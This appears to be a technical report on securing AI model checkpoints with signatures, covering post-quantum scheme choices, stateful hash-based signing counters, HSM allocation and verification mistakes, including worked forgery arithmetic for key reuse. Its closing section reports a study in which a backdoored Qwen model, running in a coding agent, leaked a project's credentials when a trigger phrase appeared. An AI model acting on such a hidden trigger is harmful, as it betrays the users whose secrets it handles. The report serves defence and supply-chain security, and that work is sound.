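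Officials have not named the affected algorithms. On 3 December, NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published a short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and promising a faster timetable for retiring the older ones. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that the statement gave no new dates. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's expression of confidence refers to the research Anthropic reported, so it doesn't seem to cover the private disclosures.

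Outsiders have tried to work out the rest. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from the wording of the guidance that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thinks RSA and P-384 might do as a stopgap and sees no new concern about ML-DSA. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers may call a scheme broken even when the attack is far from practical. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian collects the remarks by Schneier, Prince and Joyce.

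Mozilla has acted on a similar interpretation. Officials have not told Mozilla what the discoveries are, but it understands that someone has made a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely deployed public-key system with ordinary computers. Mozilla mostly uses P-384 and RSA-4096 to check Firefox updates, and it does not believe they are at immediate risk. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, reports that Google and Mozilla both announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256.

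A model developer can replace P-256 without waiting for the details, since several informed people suspect it and replacing it takes little work. If Mozilla is right that only well-resourced states could mount the attack, they would use it on a few valuable keys. The root key of a large AI developer could be one of them, because a single forged certificate would let the attacker sign false models for every user. The published guesses all concern public-key systems rather than hash functions, but officials have not disclosed the details, so outsiders cannot rule anything out.

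### Official advice and the reasons for it

The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) is NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems. The only signature scheme it approves for all uses is ML-DSA, and it requires the largest version, ML-DSA-87. Valsorda explains that NSA aims for a uniform 256-bit security level. For signing software and firmware, CNSA 2.0 also approves LMS and XMSS, and recommends LMS with the 192-bit version of SHA-256, the setting used in the tables above.

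Among hash-based signature schemes, CNSA 2.0 allows only the single-tree ones. It excludes SLH-DSA, and it excludes HSS and XMSS^MT even though NIST approves both. A developer who wants to supply models to national security systems could therefore use ML-DSA-87 or one LMS tree, but not the HSS design of height 15 over 10. The developer could still spread out the work of key generation by having one LMS key sign ordinary certificates for other LMS keys.

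NSA gives special attention to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the keys built into devices, because owners may be unable to replace them after purchase. A developer's root key has the same problem. Government deadlines for quantum-resistant algorithms also fall within the developer's ten years. NSA announced on 1 October that new commercial national security systems must be able to support these algorithms from 2027, and that agencies must phase out by 2030 any systems that cannot. For other important federal systems, an executive order from June 2026 requires quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, Biometric Update reports. A developer who chose P-256 today would probably have to change schemes halfway through.

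Standards bodies are more cautious than NSA about stateful schemes. An IETF draft on managing their state favors stateless schemes for most uses, because a signer that restores an old backup can reuse a one-time key and make forgery possible. In the NIST publication that approves LMS and XMSS, Cooper and colleagues say these schemes do not suit general use and recommend them mainly where a developer needs a signature scheme soon, expects it to stay in service for a long time and could not practically replace it later. A root key meets the last two conditions. The first is much less pressing since NIST published the ML-DSA and SLH-DSA standards in 2024.

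### What the signing tools support

Tools for signing models lag behind this advice. Version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's model-signing software, from 2025, accepts a developer's own ECDSA key on P-256, P-384 or P-521, but does not support ML-DSA, SLH-DSA or LMS. When the signer uses a login identity instead, the software creates a P-256 key that is usable for only minutes. An attacker who later computed that key from the certificate could still sign a false manifest with it, and the log entry and timestamp would be the only evidence against the forgery.

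The developer can immediately switch from a P-256 signing key to a P-384 one. For post-quantum signatures, it can use a general cryptographic library such as OpenSSL on the same manifest. OpenSSL has supported ML-DSA and SLH-DSA since version 3.5 and has been able to verify LMS signatures since version 3.6. The developer then has to give users a program that also checks the post-quantum signature. Ryan reports that some organisations have begun using ML-DSA to sign software and certificates, so this kind of support is likely to spread.

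### A choice for the running example

Unlike the working keys, the root key is hard to replace and signs rarely, about 120 times in ten years with monthly certificates. SLH-DSA suits it well because it relies only on the hash function and the signer doesn't have to keep a record that could be lost. Even with the version that has 29,792-byte signatures, a release needs only about 37 kB of certificate and signature data, including an ML-DSA-87 working key.

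ML-DSA-87 is a reasonable choice for working keys, which sign often and which the developer can replace at any time by issuing a new certificate. If somebody breaks ML-DSA-87, the developer certifies new working keys under a different scheme, and users keep the same root key. CIRG's advice also implies using this largest version of ML-DSA, since the panel recommends the highest security level each application can support.

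LMS is the better root key when customers must follow CNSA 2.0, which excludes SLH-DSA, or when devices can verify only LMS. A tree of height 10 has 1,024 leaves, far more than 120 certificates need. With so few signatures, people can check each one by hand, which makes it much easier to avoid reusing a leaf. A single LMS tree for all million checkpoints is harder to justify. Its signatures are shorter than those of SLH-DSA, but the saving is negligible, and an automated signer would have to sign every five minutes for ten years without making the fatal mistake of reusing a leaf.

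### Two signatures in parallel

The developer can also sign each manifest with two schemes that rest on different assumptions, such as ECDSA on P-384 and ML-DSA-87. If users' software requires both signatures to pass, a forger has to break both schemes. CIRG encourages such combinations, and MIT professor Vinod Vaikuntanathan recommended them after the lattice results, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

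When a developer signs each checkpoint with two schemes, the software must require both signatures to be valid. If it accepts either one alone, an attacker needs to break only the weaker scheme. The attacker could also delete the signature they cannot forge, and the software might then treat the file as an older, single-signature release. The software must therefore know in advance that this developer always signs twice.

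Using two signature schemes requires two public keys, but users can still store a single value. The developer hashes the two keys together and publishes the 32-byte result as the root key. Each signature file contains both public keys, and the user's software checks that their hash matches the root key before using either one. The developer should also include a label in each signed message that marks it as one half of a pair, so that nobody can present either signature alone as complete.

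If both signatures are required, losing either signing key stops all signing, and a bug in either verification program can make it reject genuine checkpoints. Pairing also helps SLH-DSA less than some other schemes, because its security already relies only on the hash function, which the manifest needs anyway. Adding a second signature to SLH-DSA protects against programming errors but does not reduce the assumptions that security depends on.

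The OMS format's signature envelope, DSSE, can hold several signatures, but the Sigstore bundle around it allows only one, so the developer has to ship the second signature as a separate file. If that file is in the model's directory, the software will treat it as unexpected and reject the checkpoint, so the developer should put it elsewhere or add it to the list of ignored files before signing.

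### Re-signing old checkpoints before a break

Suppose that the developer signed its first 400,000 checkpoints with P-256 and now wants to protect them with a new scheme. It doesn't need to read the weights again, because the manifests already contain their digests. It can re-sign the whole history in four steps:

1. Take the 400,000 manifests from its own protected records, not from a public mirror where someone may have planted a forgery.
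2. Hash each manifest into a leaf and build a hash tree.
3. Sign the top of the tree with the new scheme.
4. Publish the new signature and an inclusion path of 19 hashes (608 bytes) for each checkpoint.

The tree takes less than a second to compute. Users then check an old checkpoint the same way as any other in a batch. Their software should stop accepting P-256 signatures that come without a path from the tree, or forgers could keep using the old scheme.

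If the root key itself uses the weak scheme, it has to sign its replacement, and users' software has to accept the change, before anyone can forge the old key's signature. After that, software that still trusts the old key can't distinguish a forged replacement from the genuine one. If timestamp authorities and log witnesses also sign with 256-bit curves, an attacker can forge their signatures too, so the developer can't use them to prove which manifests are old. Log heads that many people saved before the break still help, because a saved 32-byte hash doesn't depend on any signature.

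If the developer has closed down, an archive can do part of this work. It could build a tree over the old signatures and their manifests and have a timestamp authority sign the top under a strong scheme. This proves that each old signature existed before the break, when only the developer could have made it. Here the leaves must include the signatures, because the archive has no authority of its own to vouch for the models.

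People who find an attack on a signature scheme may keep it secret, as they did in late 2026, so a developer can't plan to re-sign just before the scheme is broken. Re-signing takes only one new signature for the whole release history, so the developer should do it as soon as the scheme comes under serious suspicion.

### If the hash function weakens

Re-signing digests does not help if the digests become unreliable. The fix the developer needs depends on which property of the hash function fails.

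If attackers learn to find collisions, as they did for the hash functions MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017, existing digests remain safe against outsiders, who need a second preimage. But from then on, a supplier could prepare two files with the same digest. The developer should re-sign the existing manifests with an outside timestamp, to prove that they predate the attack, and use a new hash function for every new checkpoint. It can then rehash the old files at its own pace.

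If attackers learn to find second preimages, every old manifest becomes worthless as evidence. The developer has to read each file from a copy it trusts, compute a new digest and sign that. At the 21 GB per second of one 64-core machine, or 1 TB per second from a large storage cluster, this takes:

| Files to read | Amount | At 21 GB/s | At 1 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 releases | 1 PB | 13 hours | 17 minutes |
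| 1,000,000 training checkpoints | 1 EB | 1.5 years | 12 days |

If an attack on the hash function appeared suddenly, the developer would have to rehash the releases first and might leave many training checkpoints unprotected for months.

A weak hash function also breaks the signatures built from it, so an SLH-DSA or LMS root key would need replacing. Both schemes have versions that use SHAKE256, whose internal design differs from SHA-256's.

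The developer can avoid most of this work by recording both a SHA-256 and a SHA3-256 digest for every shard from the start. An attacker who wants to swap a shard then has to match both digests, which is at least as hard as matching the stronger of the two. The developer reads the data only once, and the second set of digests adds 32 KB to each checkpoint's manifest, or 32 GB over the whole history. If SHA-256 fails in the eighth year, the developer re-signs the manifests under a new hash function and tells users to check the SHA3-256 digests, without reading the exabyte again.

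## Running a signer that must never use a key twice

A developer who signs with LMS, HSS or XMSS must ensure, for the life of the root key, that no one-time key ever signs two different messages. The signer has to track only one number, the index of the next unused leaf, but over ten years a crash, a restored backup or a worn-out device can set that number back.

### What a forger gains from a second signature

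A Lamport signature reveals one of two secrets for each bit of the digest. Suppose a forger has seen k signatures from the same key, on unrelated 256-bit digests. At any one bit, all k digests have the same value with probability 2^(1−k). The forger then knows only one secret for that bit, so a forged digest has to match it there. At every other bit the forger knows both secrets and can sign either value. On average, 256 × 2^(1−k) bits remain to be matched:

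| Signatures seen | Bits to match | Digests the forger must try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 2^256 |
| 2 | 128 | 2^128 |
| 3 | 64 | 2^64 |
| 4 | 32 | 2^32 |
| 5 | 16 | 65,536 |

Forging a signature is still impractical after one accidental reuse of a Lamport key, but it becomes practical after the key has signed four times. At 50 million hashes per second, the rate that the LMS measurements imply for one server, 2^32 attempts take less than a minute and a half.

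Winternitz chains, which LMS and XMSS use, fail sooner. A forger can always move up a chain by hashing, so two signatures give the forger every position from the lower of the two revealed values upwards. The checksum no longer prevents this, because the forger can combine low values from both signatures. The shortened digest 63F1E90B has the checksum 3D. Suppose the same key also signs 9A274C85, whose checksum is 3F:

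| Chain | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signature | 6 | 3 | F | 1 | E | 9 | 0 | B | 3 | D |
| Second signature | 9 | A | 2 | 7 | 4 | C | 8 | 5 | 3 | F |
| Lowest value the forger holds | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 3 | D |
| Forged signature | B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 | B | 2 | 9 | 3 | D |

The forger can sign B7856B29, which the developer never signed, because each of its digits, including those of its checksum 3D, is at least as large as the corresponding digit in the third row. About one in 400 random digests has this property.

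Full-length digests make forgery after key reuse slower, but not slow enough to be safe. With LMS at a 192-bit hash and 256-position chains, as in the running example, a random digest fits the 24 digest chains about once in 2^17 attempts for a typical pair of signatures. The two checksum chains raise the total to very roughly 2^26, or 70 million attempts, which takes a few seconds. Some pairs need a hundred times more or fewer attempts. With 16-position chains and a 256-bit hash, the same estimate gives between 2^42 and 2^58 attempts for most pairs, depending mainly on the two checksums. An attacker with enough graphics processors could manage much of that range.

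Groot Bruinderink and Hülsing (2016), in *Oops, I did it again*, were the first to analyse these attacks carefully, for Lamport's scheme, an optimised variant and Winternitz chains. They found that the schemes remain asymptotically secure after two signatures, meaning that the attack becomes infeasible if the digest is long enough, but that forging a Winternitz signature is practical at the lengths people use. Fluhrer (2023), in *Oops, I did it again revisited; another look at reusing one-time signatures*, found that the Winternitz analysis had wrongly treated certain probabilities as independent. His correction makes the situation "both better and worse" than the 2016 paper concluded, and he agrees that reuse allows practical forgeries.

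The forger can also write a manifest for a malicious model and change the randomiser until the digest is one they can sign. The other one-time keys have separate secrets, so the damage is limited to one leaf. If the developer notices the reuse, it can sign the two affected manifests again with unused leaves and tell users to reject everything signed with the reused leaf.

### The order of operations

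A signer avoids reuse by working in a fixed order:

1. Reserve the next leaf, say number 5,000.
2. Write "next leaf: 5,001" to permanent storage and wait until the write is complete.
3. Sign the manifest with leaf 5,000.
4. Release the signature.

A crash at any point in this sequence is harmless:

| Crash after step | State when the signer restarts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Next leaf is 5,000 | None, because leaf 5,000 has signed nothing |
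| 2 | Next leaf is 5,001 | Leaf 5,000 is wasted |
| 3 | Next leaf is 5,001 | Leaf 5,000 is wasted, and nobody has seen its signature |
| 4 | Next leaf is 5,001 | None, though the requester may not have received the signature and may ask again |

If the signer releases the signature before it updates the counter, a crash between the two steps leaves the counter at 5,000. The signer then uses the same leaf for the next manifest and has released two signatures from that leaf.

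Software most often goes wrong at the second step. As Cooper and colleagues explain, many operating systems keep a file write in a memory cache and put it on the disk later. If the program releases the signature and the machine loses power before then, the old number is still on the disk. The program therefore has to force the write to disk and wait for confirmation before releasing the signature. Some hardware has a monotonic counter, which goes up every time a program reads it. A signer that takes its leaf numbers from such a counter may waste leaves but can't easily repeat them.

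If a request times out, the signer must not sign the manifest again with the same leaf, even though the manifest has not changed. A new randomiser gives a new digest, and signing two digests with one leaf can let an attacker forge a signature. A similar problem arises in HSS, where some implementations sign the root of the current lower tree again for every checkpoint. This is safe only if the result is identical each time, and an attacker who disturbs the device's electronics during the calculation can make it sign a different value with the same key. NIST therefore requires the device to sign each root once and store the signature.

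### How counters go backwards

ECDSA signers have a similar rule against reusing their secret number k, and they have often broken it. Jacquot and Donnet, in *Oops. . . I Did It Again. I Reused my Nonce*, found many violations in signatures on several blockchains. ECDSA software can avoid reuse by calculating k from the private key and the message, but an LMS signer depends on its record of which keys it has used.

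The IETF draft on managing that record, by Wiggers and colleagues (2026), describes several ways in which a correct program can still end up with an old counter:

- **Cloned virtual machines.** An operator copies a running machine to move or enlarge a service. Both copies hold the same key and the same next leaf, and both carry on signing.
- **Restored backups.** A disk fails and staff restore last night's copy. At 274 checkpoints a day, the signer may repeat up to 274 leaves.
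- **Two signers with one key.** A standby machine takes over because it has lost contact with the main one, which is still working. The same happens inside a single machine if two processes read the counter before either one updates it.

Model developers also risk reusing keys when they restart training jobs from saved state, which they do routinely. This risk is inferred from how training works, not from a reported incident. Suppose a job holds the signing key and saves the next leaf number along with the step counter and the optimiser's arrays. It signs a checkpoint every 100 steps and saves a full copy for resuming every 1,000. If it crashes just after step 10,400 and restarts from step 10,000, the leaf number goes back too, so the new checkpoints for steps 10,100 to 10,400 reuse four leaves. Their weights will probably differ slightly from the first versions because GPU arithmetic rarely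 repeats exactly, and the randomisers differ in any case. Researchers also start several experiments from one checkpoint, and every branch would begin with the same leaf number.

The counter must therefore stay out of anything the laboratory saves, copies or restores as part of training. The simplest arrangement is a separate signing service. The training job sends it the digest of a manifest and receives a signature, but has no access to the key or the counter. The service should not run on a virtual machine that administrators snapshot.

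For the same reason, the developer should not tie leaf numbers to training steps. A training run that restarts produces the same step twice, with different weights. Wiggers and colleagues describe using a program's version number as the counter, so that version n always uses leaf n. This could work for the 1,000 releases if the developer never builds the same release number twice and skips a number after a failed attempt.

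### Keeping the counter in hardware

For NIST, Cooper and colleagues require the key and its counter to be kept in an HSM with Level 3 physical security, a grade in the US standard for cryptographic hardware. The HSM's software must be fixed or tightly restricted, and the HSM must store the new leaf number before it releases a signature or accepts another request. It must never export the private key, even in encrypted form, so that nobody can clone the key or restore an old copy. Wiggers and colleagues also recommend dedicated hardware, because software alone cannot easily prevent a counter from being set back.

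The drawback is that the key is lost when the device fails. Wiggers and colleagues expect such devices to last 5 to 10 years, so an HSM bought on the first day may fail before the developer's ten years of signing are over. With an ordinary signature scheme, the developer would copy the key to a second HSM, but two copies of an LMS key could sign with the same one-time key. The developer instead has to give different one-time keys to different devices from the outset.

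### Dividing the leaves between devices

The developer can divide a single LMS tree into sectors, each held by a different HSM. A tree of height 20 splits into four subtrees of height 18, each with 262,144 leaves. Each HSM generates its own seed and builds one subtree. Three more hashes combine the four subtree roots into the root key, and each HSM stores the two upper hashes that complete its inclusion paths. The signatures have the same format and length as any other LMS signatures from a tree of height 20. No two HSMs share a one-time key, so they don't need to communicate while signing. The HSM maker Crypto4A has signed its own firmware this way since 2018. Current NIST rules do not allow this method, because they require every leaf of an LMS tree to come from one seed.

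The rules allow HSS with the lower trees on separate devices. One HSM holds the root tree and signs the public keys of lower trees that other HSMs generate. Cooper and colleagues work through an example of a key that needs to make at most 10,000 signatures. The organisation creates 20 lower trees of 1,024 leaves, ten on each of two devices, so either device alone could make all 10,000. If the HSM with the root tree fails, the organisation cannot certify any more lower trees. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend creating every lower tree at the start, which may mean buying devices years before anyone needs them.

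A spare root key removes that weak point. The developer generates a second key on a second HSM, and users' software accepts signatures that lead to either key. Two LMS public keys total about 100 bytes. Users who prefer a single value can store a hash of both keys, as with paired signature schemes. The spare has to be in place before the first key fails.

| Method | Signature, 192-bit hash | Allowed by NIST's 2020 rules | Main drawback |
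|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of one tree of height 20 | 1,144 bytes | No | All sectors must exist before the root key does |
| HSS, height 10 over 10 | 1,852 bytes | Yes | New lower trees need the root device |
| Spare root keys, each a tree of height 20 | 1,144 bytes | Yes | Users must accept more than one key |

Wiggers and colleagues also describe a backup in case every device fails. The developer generates extra lower trees, has the root tree sign them, exports their seeds to secure storage and deletes the seeds from the device. After such a failure, staff load one seed into a new HSM, delete it from the backup and check its hash. Because a spare seed has never signed anything, restoring it can't rewind a counter, provided that nobody loads it twice. This too conflicts with NIST's ban on exporting keys.

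Another approach gives each time period its own leaves, as in the VPN design with four-hour certificates. A replacement device waits for the next period, then starts on leaves the old device can't have used. The developer now depends on the clock instead of the counter, so if the clock goes back, the device can reuse leaves.

### Warnings and audits

A signer that runs out of leaves stops without notice unless someone tracks how many remain. Wiggers and colleagues suggest a warning that the operator must explicitly acknowledge. At 274 checkpoints a day, a warning at 50,000 remaining leaves gives the developer six months to introduce a successor. If several devices share the leaves, each needs its own threshold.

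Anyone can audit for reuse, because every LMS signature includes its leaf number. Two different manifests signed with the same number under the same tree show that the signer has failed. If the developer puts all its signatures in a transparency log, outsiders can search them all for duplicates. This audit finds a reuse only after both signatures are public, when a forger may already be at work. To catch a reuse earlier, the developer can place a second machine between the signer and the outside world. That machine keeps its own list of released leaf numbers and blocks any duplicate, so the developer can discard the second signature and stop the signer before a forger can see it.

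### The dispute over NIST's export ban

HSM makers and their customers objected to a rule that forbids backing up keys. In *Update on SP 800-208*, Moody (2024) announced on NIST's public post-quantum cryptography mailing list that the agency planned to allow key export while limiting the risk. NIST presented its plans that November, and Crypto4A said that one of the proposed schemes matched its own sectors. The company asked NIST to permit a separate seed for each sector and to standardise an export format, so customers could move keys between manufacturers. Jeff Andersen, another participant, wanted each HSM to generate the seed for its own sector, which would avoid sharing secrets.

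The revision has been slow. NIST's project page *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures*, last updated in April 2025, describes the work as under way. ICMC's *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026) lists a session at an April 2026 cryptography conference that was still about NIST's plans and timetable. A developer buying HSMs now should follow the 2020 rules and ask the manufacturer whether it will support sectors later.

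Several people on the mailing list doubted that the revision was worth making. Simo Sorce of Red Hat pointed out that SLH-DSA has the good properties of LMS without failing critically when someone restores a backup, and asked why NIST should make LMS easier to use. Mike Ounsworth had the same question. John Mattsson wanted NIST to prioritize more SLH-DSA parameter sets, and cited a draft from Norway's security authority that left out LMS and XMSS. The authority replied that its final version would recommend both for suitable uses and that it supported the revision.

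Sebastien Riou of PQShield gave the main technical argument for LMS. Chips that check their own firmware at start-up need a small, fast verifier and may have to start within a tight time limit, and he considered SLH-DSA too slow for that. He saw little benefit from LMS in larger systems, where hashing the software takes most of the time. Checking a 1 TB checkpoint is an extreme case of this, so his argument gives a model developer no reason to accept the burden of a counter.

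Riou also proposed backing up the seed like any other key and keeping the counter on other devices. Sorce objected that separating the two makes it easier to use the seed with a wrong counter. He preferred to give each HSM small blocks of leaves and accept losing a block if a device is destroyed.

The other argument, from Andersen, was that CNSA 2.0 excludes SLH-DSA. He said he had taken part in several calls asking NSA to accept it for secure start-up, without success. Sorce replied that the CNSA 2.0 list should change.

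NIST has since reduced the remaining advantage of LMS in signature size. In April 2026 it published a draft with six versions of SLH-DSA with smaller signatures, intended for software, firmware and certificates (NIST, 2026). Each key is limited to 2^24 signatures, about 16.8 million. According to Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*, one of these versions has signatures of 3,856 bytes, about half the size of those of SLH-DSA-128s, and verifies about twice as fast as LMS with 256-position chains. Signing takes 500 times as long as with SLH-DSA-128s, or very roughly 100 seconds on one processor core, which would be acceptable for one daily batch.

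NIST warns that these keys also have a limit on the number of signatures, but a rough count is enough to stay below it. A developer with a million checkpoints would use about 6% of the limit. If restoring a backup set the count back by 274, the total would be slightly low, but no signature would become forgeable.

### Four sites, one of them destroyed

Suppose the developer has to use stateful signatures and wants four sites to share 2^20 of them. The obvious plan gives each site a quarter, or 262,144 leaves. Together the sites sign 274 checkpoints a day, or about 69 each.

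If a fire destroys the fourth site after five years, when each site has used 125,000 leaves, the site's remaining 137,144 leaves are lost. The other three sites have 411,432 leaves between them but need 500,000 for the second five years, so they run out after 4.1 years, about eleven months early. Restoring the fourth site's key from the previous night's backup would save its leaves, but the signer could then reuse up to 69 leaves it had used since the backup.

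Sorce's small blocks solve the problem, and HSS makes them possible within the 2020 rules:

1. A root HSM, kept away from all four sites, holds a root tree of height 10. It can certify 1,024 lower trees of 1,024 leaves each.
2. Each site's HSM generates its own lower trees. At any time it has one in use and one certified spare.
3. When a site starts its spare, after about 15 days, it generates another tree and asks the root HSM to certify it. Staff check that the request is genuine, because a false tree could sign anything.
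4. The site erases the seed of each finished tree.

The same fire now wastes at most two lower trees, or 2,048 leaves. About 546,500 leaves remain, enough for the second five years with roughly 170 days to spare. The three surviving sites each sign 91 checkpoints a day, so each needs a new lower tree every 11 days.

The developer must treat every leaf in the fourth site's two trees as used, since nobody can tell which signatures left the site before the fire. It should never rebuild those trees elsewhere. If the site had only lost its network connection, it could keep signing from its own trees without risk of overlap. If thieves had taken the HSM, the developer would revoke the two lower public keys. The thieves could not sign under the site's older trees, because step 4 had already erased the seeds for those trees.

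If the root HSM fails, each site has at most two trees left, which is less than a month of signatures at the full rate. The developer therefore needs a spare root key on a second HSM in another place, and users' software has to accept the spare key from the first day.

CNSA 2.0 doesn't allow HSS, so a supplier to national security systems would replace the lower trees with separately certified LMS keys of height 10. The allocation of leaves and the limits on what a fire can destroy stay the same.

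## Verifying a checkpoint and reading the result

The developer signs each batch of checkpoints once, but every user must verify the checkpoint they download and may have to verify it again on each machine that loads it. Suppose a researcher wants training checkpoint 614,203, which the developer saved in the seventh year. The developer keeps an SLH-DSA-256s root key offline, certifies a new ML-DSA-87 working key each month, and signs one batch of about 274 manifests a day.

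### Six steps for one checkpoint

The researcher works in this order:

1. Take the root key from local storage, having obtained it earlier by a route separate from the download.
2. Check the root key's signature on the working key's certificate. The certificate must cover manifests under `training/`, and the batch's timestamp must fall within its dates and before any revocation.
3. Use the working key to check the signature on the top of that day's hash tree.
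4. Hash the manifest into a leaf, combine it with the inclusion path, and compare the result with the signed top.
5. Read the manifest. The model name and training step must match the request, and the directory must contain exactly the listed files.
6. Hash every shard and compare each digest with its entry.

The table counts the work in SHA-256 steps of 64 bytes each.

| Step | Data to read | Hash steps |
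|---|---|---|
| 1. Root key | 64 bytes | 0 |
| 2. Certificate and its signature | 32 KB | About 5,000 |
| 3. Batch signature | 4.6 KB | About 300 |
| 4. Manifest and nine path hashes | 316 KB | About 5,000 |
| 5. Names and file list | Already in memory | 0 |
| 6. Files | 1 TB | 15.6 billion |

The first five steps take less than a millionth of the work, so the researcher can finish them before downloading any weights. At one gigabit per second, the 353 KB they require arrives in about 3 milliseconds, while the weights take 2.2 hours. The researcher can then hash each shard as it arrives.

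The step that fails suggests the cause. If the certificate fails, the researcher may have an outdated root key, or someone may have forged the certificate. If one 1 GB shard in 1,000 fails, it was probably damaged during download, and fetching it again should fix it. If every shard fails but the manifest passes, someone has probably repacked or converted the files. An attacker could also cause any of these failures, so the researcher shouldn't load the checkpoint until every step passes.

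Hashing only a sample of the shards is unsafe. Liu and Tsai note that the number of random samples needed to catch m altered units among N is proportional to N/m, and an attacker may need to alter very little. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the BadEngram attack changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters in one experiment. In a 1 TB checkpoint that is 200 MB, which could fit in a single shard. If it did, a user who hashed 100 of the 1,000 shards would have a 10% chance of catching the change.

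The root key needs the most care because every later step depends on it, but the researcher has to obtain it only once. They can get the 64-byte key from two unrelated sources, such as the developer's website and software they already have, and check that the copies match. The verification program must also be genuine, since a fake one could accept any checkpoint.

### Download, registry and load

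CoSAI recommends checking a model right after download and again just before loading it. The check at download catches damage in transit and tampering by a mirror. Hubs can also check models when publishers upload them, and CoSAI suggests they reject any model with an invalid signature or with files missing from its manifest. The hub's check adds little for users who verify the model themselves, but it protects the hub's own systems.

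Many companies copy approved models into an internal registry, which is a good place to enforce rules. In CoSAI's order, the company compares the signer's identity with its policy, verifies the files, and then applies any other rules, such as a ban on pickle files. The registry can record the approval by signing the manifest's digest with a company key. The machines that run the model should still check the developer's signature, which takes milliseconds. Otherwise, anyone who stole the company key could approve any file.

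Checking a model when it is loaded catches any changes to the stored files since it entered the registry. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking at every load, partly because insiders can tamper with models too. They cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. At the slow hashing rate used earlier, a 64-core machine takes 48 seconds to hash 1 TB. Hashing the data while loading it avoids reading the disk twice.

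Some systems save time by storing the result of an earlier check. Spoczynski and Melara warn that a stored "pass" becomes wrong if someone later changes the model, and that attackers can target the stored results.

### Between the check and the load

A typical verification program opens a shard, hashes it and closes it. The loading program later opens the same file by name. Anyone who can write to that disk can swap the file in between, so the model can pass the check and still load with altered weights. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

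The simplest defence is for the program to read each shard into memory once, hash it there and load the weights from the same memory. Another option is to copy the files to a disk that other users can't write to, then verify and load them there. Linux's fs-verity feature builds a hash tree over a file's 4 KB blocks and checks each block whenever a program reads it from disk.

These defences protect the weights only as far as the computer's main memory, not during their transfer to the GPU, the gap Spoczynski and Melara describe.

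### Checking on the GPU

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory. This protects against tampering at the hub, in transit, on the user's disk or in main memory. It also suits machines that move weights straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the main processor.

Hashing the weights in place on the GPU takes little extra memory. For the 8.6 GB model GPT2-XL, Sentry needed 54 MB, compared with 8.6 GB when it first copied the weights into one continuous block. At the same ratio, a 1 TB model would need about 6 GB, spread over all its GPUs. The developer has to publish a digest computed in the same way.

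An attacker can still change the weights after the check. Spoczynski and Melara show a monitoring command that repeats the check every 30 seconds, which shortens the attacker's opportunity but doesn't remove it. Gan and Ghodsi also assume the user's machine hasn't been compromised. An intruder who controls it could replace the verification program with one that always reports success.

Hardware attestation addresses this problem. A processor with this feature runs a program in an isolated area of memory and signs a statement identifying that program, using a key that the chip's maker has certified. A remote user who trusts the chip's maker can check the statement to confirm that the genuine verification program ran, without having to trust the machine's operator.

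Most of this is not yet available for models on GPUs. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation as a future capability of their system, dependent on new Intel hardware. The cloud company CoreWeave announced in October 2026 that customers can require attestation before a system releases decryption keys or starts a workload, and that it plans to extend protection to data in use on GPUs. A related standard ties a model's weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

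### Mistakes that let a bad checkpoint pass

Verification software can run without errors and still protect nobody. A company can find the common mistakes by giving its own software checkpoints that should fail:

| Mistake | Sign | Test that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The root key comes from the same place as the model | One script downloads both | Replace the model, signature and key with a matching false set |
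| Any valid signer passes | The command names no expected key or identity | Sign a copy with a brand-new key |
| Unlisted files pass | The directory holds files that are not in the manifest | Add one extra file |
| A missing signature counts as a pass | The log shows a warning and the model loads anyway | Delete the signature file |
| The wrong checkpoint passes | Nothing compares the manifest's name and step with the request | Substitute another checkpoint with its genuine signature |

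The commands in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* come close to the mistake in the first row. They download a model and its signature from NGC, NVIDIA's model catalogue, then fetch NVIDIA's certificate from the same service. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace all three, and the software would still report "Verification succeeded." The commands do protect users against changes made after the download. To guard against an intruder at NGC, a user can save the certificate, confirm its hash through a source independent of NGC, and use that copy from then on. NVIDIA recommends this kind of hash check for the verification program, and it is just as necessary for the certificate.

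Many models have no signature. CoSAI expects companies to work with partners at different stages of adoption and says their systems should fall back gracefully when a partner offers less evidence. But if the software decides separately for each file whether to accept a missing signature, an attacker can get a tampered file accepted by deleting its signature. So the company should keep a list of the publishers that sign, and reject any unsigned file under their names.

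### What a pass does not show

A passing check shows that the files are the ones the signer signed. The model could still be unsafe, for example if someone planted a backdoor before signing.

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, describes how cheaply a model can be backdoored. Researchers at the security company used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. They then ran the altered model in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that works on the files of a software project. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials. The researchers wrote that almost nothing a company runs today would detect such a backdoor. They tested only one small model that they had altered themselves, so the result doesn't show how common such backdoors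 are.

Abliterated models are copies edited to stop them refusing requests. The editor finds the direction in the weights that produces refusals and subtracts it. According to ProjectDiscovery, wanting a model without refusals is the most common reason people download modified weights without checking what is inside.

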